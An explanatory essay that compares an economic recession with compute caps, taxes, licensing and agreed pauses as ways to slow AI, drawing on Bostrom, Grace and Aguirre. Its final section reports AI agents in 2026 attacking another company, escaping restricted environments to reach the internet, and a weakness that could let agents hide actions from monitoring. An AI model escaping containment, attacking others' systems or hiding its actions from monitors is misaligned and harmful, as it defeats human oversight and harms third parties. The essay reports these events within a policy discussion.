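Most of what people lose in a recession has nothing to do with AI. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts to put world output for 2026 at just over $128 trillion. A 1% contraction would cost about $1.28 trillion, or $1.26 trillion based on the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April. Even this mild contraction would cost about 1.8 times the roughly $725 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest that year, and it would probably leave most of their investment in place.

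How much of it would disappear is uncertain, so the table tries several answers.

| Fall in the four companies' investment | Investment avoided | World output lost per dollar avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $7 billion | $177 |
| 10% | $73 billion | $18 |
| 30% | $218 billion | $6 |
| 100% | $725 billion | $1.77 |

If AI investment fell in proportion to the economy, the 1% row would apply. Funding for early-stage start-ups falls much more than that in recessions, but the companies that buy most of the chips have lately based their spending more on hopes for AI than on the business cycle. World output fell by 3% in 2020, according to the IMF, yet OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in May of that year.

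The true cost would be higher than the table shows, because people would also lose the growth they would otherwise have had. In April the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 2.6% in 2027 at market exchange rates. If it shrank by 1% instead, the loss that year would be more than $4 trillion.

Cutting AI investment directly would also hurt the economy. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the IMF still expected growth of 3.1% in 2026, because strong AI investment was offsetting the effects of a war in the Middle East that kept oil above $100 a barrel. If the four companies cut their investment by 30%, and nobody else hired the builders or bought the materials, world output would fall by about 0.17%. Knock-on losses might double that. An abrupt halt could do more damage. The IMF listed a sudden loss of faith in AI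 profits among the main threats to growth, and countries that supply AI hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia, would probably suffer early. Limits that tighten over several years would give them time to find other customers.

### Putting protective technology first

In a 2002 article on existential risks, Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, rather than changing the pace of all technology. He called this differential technological development. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could use it to attack. He doubted that a permanent ban could work against a technology with large commercial potential, at least if people could develop it without rare materials or large factories. The most advanced AI needs very large factories and data centres, so his doubt applies less to it than to the small-scale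 work that Joy feared.

The toy race between unsafe AI and safety work shows how much the split of effort between them matters. When people could divide up safety work, it finished five years after unsafe AI, and halving the economy widened the gap to ten years. If the economy stays the same size but 2 of the 10 units of yearly effort on AI move to safety work, raising it from 4 units to 6, unsafe AI takes 12.5 years and safety work takes 10. Safety work then finishes two and a half years before unsafe AI, with the same total effort each year.

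This optimistically assumes that people and computers are equally useful in both kinds of work. Technologies are also hard to sort into protective and dangerous ones. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it then helped make chatbots popular, which drew far more money into AI.

### Limits, taxes, licences and pauses

Narrower tools restrict AI work directly instead of relying on an economic contraction to reduce research. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposed hard caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Developers would first have to measure and report their use. Governments would then enforce the caps by law and through security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones. Aguirre considers this feasible because only a handful of companies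 make specialised AI chips.

A cap acts on the second link, from less research to a later arrival. It spares the rest of the economy, smaller AI systems, and any safety experiments researchers can do on those systems. But better algorithms gradually weaken a fixed cap. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that they multiply the value of computing power by 3.5 a year. If that rate holds and the computing power used for training would otherwise double each year, effective computing power would multiply by 7 a year without a cap and by 3.5 with one. Two years' worth of progress would then take a little over three years, or between 2.4 and 4 years across their uncertainty range. The delay would be longer if researchers could run fewer large experiments, or if governments kept lowering the cap.

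A tax on computing power acts on the same link but lets companies decide which projects to drop. If a tax added 50% to the price of everything the four companies buy, and they still spent $725 billion in total, they would get a third less equipment and governments would collect about $242 billion. If computing power doubles every year, a lasting cut of a third delays AI by about seven months, the same as the two-year slump in the earlier example. But a government can spend the tax revenue on safety work or return it to taxpayers, whereas nobody receives the output lost in a recession. The richest developers could most easily afford the tax, so it might concentrate AI among fewer developers.

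Under Aguirre's licensing proposal, developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building or releasing them, while weaker systems would face lighter rules. Unlike a recession, which ends whether or not anyone has used the time well, a licensing rule stays in force until the developer produces the evidence. Licensing therefore also acts on the third and fourth links, and it gives companies a commercial reason to pay for safety work. It works only if regulators know what evidence to ask for. Without a convincing test, they might block everything for decades or approve systems based on paperwork alone.

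Aguirre would also make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody had been careless. That should discourage accidents a company could survive, but it does less to prevent extinction because nobody could sue afterward.

In an agreed pause, developers stop training more capable systems for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. This can protect safety work better than the other tools, because staff and chips stay in place and can switch to it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Six months might have made little difference, since companies could have spent them preparing the next training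 run. A pause shortly before dangerous AI arrives would give safety researchers better models to study than an earlier pause would, but nobody knows when that will be.

### Why people dismissed slowing AI

Katja Grace suggested in 2013 that economic growth might give safety researchers more time. Her later essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), asked why people who feared AI so rarely tried to slow it. In her caricature of the conversations around her, people spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, gave up, and then refused to consider stopping dangerous AI because they thought it delusional to expect so many people to cooperate. She thought they should be as ambitious about stopping dangerous AI as they had been about designing a good one. She suspected that some of them associated slowing AI with sabotage or terrorism, and that others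 hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives.

Grace's definition of slowing includes a general decline in AI funding, but none of the possible actions she lists involves shrinking the economy. They range from not working on AI progress oneself to restricting the production and sale of chips. Publishing less, one of her ideas, has a precedent from the 1940s, when Leo Szilard and other physicists tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some authors sent papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely.

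Many people believe that someone will build any useful technology, even if others decide not to. Bostrom illustrated this attitude in *Superintelligence* with scientists who protest that a policymaker's proposal to cut funding for a risky field would be futile. Grace answered with examples of valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Human cloning is another example, since few scientists anywhere pursue it.

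She also listed nuclear power, which shows how one industry can slow down without the rest. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that it would supply more than half of American electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about 20%. Strict regulation was one of several causes, and the American economy kept growing. AI may be harder to hold back because, unlike a reactor, a finished model can be copied by anyone who obtains it.

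Grace's answer to the fear of rivals starts with a simple arms race between two players. A player spends 1 unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Grace then adds a chance that everything is destroyed if either player builds, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows one player's average result.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
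| Do not build | 0 | −10 |
| Build, no chance of disaster | 9 | −1 |
| Build, 50% chance of disaster | −1 | −6 |
| Build, certain disaster | −11 | −11 |

On these payoffs, a player should build regardless of what the rival does if the risk is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Between those thresholds, such as at a 50% risk, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does.

Grace made up the numbers and noted that extinction is far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. If extinction counted as a loss of 1,000 units, the lower threshold would drop from 45% to below 1%, so almost any danger would make restraint the better choice for a player whose rival also holds back. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because a player facing a determined rival cannot escape the danger by abstaining. The game therefore gives a strong reason to seek an agreement and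 a much weaker reason to stop alone. It assumes that a second builder adds no danger, but two companies rushing to beat each other would probably add some.

In a more detailed model, Grace found a case in which one side should slow down even though the other is racing. In that case, half the benefit of the slower side's safety work reaches the rival, and making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a better chance of winning.

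Some people feared that calling for restraint would betray their friends at AI companies. Grace replied that those friends did not want to destroy the world either, and that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%. To people who thought a delay of a year or two would be useless, she pointed out that opinion can change very fast, as it did about Covid in February 2020. She wasn't much worried about ignorant regulators, because obstructing something takes far less understanding than making it work.

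That last argument could also support a recession, since a recession obstructs almost everything, but the less closely a measure concerns AI, the more of its harm falls on people outside the field. Grace also preferred actions that look good on most views of the world to plans that are terrible if one detailed model is wrong. A planned recession does very badly by that standard because it certainly hurts people and helps only if all four links in the argument are true.

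She left open whether fast progress now would be smoother and less surprising, and whether it would give researchers more years to study advanced AI before it becomes dangerous. She tentatively guessed that some attempts to slow AI in the near term would be good, but she mainly asked people to think about it.

Some readers accepted many of her arguments and still opposed slowing AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought slowing AI would leave a larger hardware overhang, and a similar reserve of better algorithms, for a future AI to exploit. He also expected restrictions to fall hardest on careful companies. If the public demanded limits on firms that try to build human-level AI, a firm that dismissed the idea and claimed to make ordinary tools might escape those limits. Another reader doubted the public would be easy to convince, because the reader's own friends and family had found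 the idea of dangerous AI crazy.

### Problems that both approaches share

A country that slows down alone, whether through a law or a recession, risks falling behind its rivals. Governments can negotiate direct limits on AI, for example by agreeing to cap their largest data centres and let inspectors count the chips, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing to put their economies into recession together.

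A recession that reduces chip purchases creates less hardware overhang than a pause in training during which chipmakers carry on as before. Limits on the production or sale of chips have the same advantage.

Enforcement is mainly a problem for direct limits, because slowing the economy by making investors cautious does not require inspectors. As algorithms improve, people may be able to build a dangerous system with far fewer chips, and critics of an indefinite ban fear that maintaining it would require a worldwide police state. This objection is serious for a ban meant to last centuries, but much weaker for a limit of ten or twenty years on data centres that use as much electricity as a city, because they are difficult to hide.

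Most of the other objections to a contraction apply weakly or not at all to a cap on AI training. A cap would not cut the incomes of farmers in poor countries unless it caused a wider slump. Legislatures have the power to pass one and can openly explain their reasons. If it fails, they can repeal it, and the companies and their staff will mostly still be there. Donors who hold AI shares would lose money, so safety charities might still lose donations, but a tax or a public grant could replace them.

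Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that slower growth was probably good news, but even he did not propose that anyone cause it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see more promise in delaying a single dangerous technology than in slowing the whole economy.

### Pauses and appeals in 2026

In 2026 two leading developers stopped some of their own work over safety concerns. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause covered the company's most capable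 models and lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, which let them escape, move between machines and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before it restarted. The eleven-day pause was about a twentieth as long as the seven-month delay in the recession example, but OpenAI spent it on a specific danger it had just seen. The work improved the security around the models, which is easier than making a model that would not try to escape.

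OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart. The Straits Times noted that on 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

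Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. None of these pauses lasted long enough to show whether rivals would take advantage of a longer one.

The public appeals, including the employees' July letter, asked for more. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

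President Trump refused to slow AI and vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" it. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. By December he was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, which would also give the government a financial reason to oppose limits on chips.

By the start of December, OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, which left local opposition to new data centres as the largest direct restraint expected on AI. Based on UBS's estimate of lost capacity, this opposition might delay AI by less than four months.
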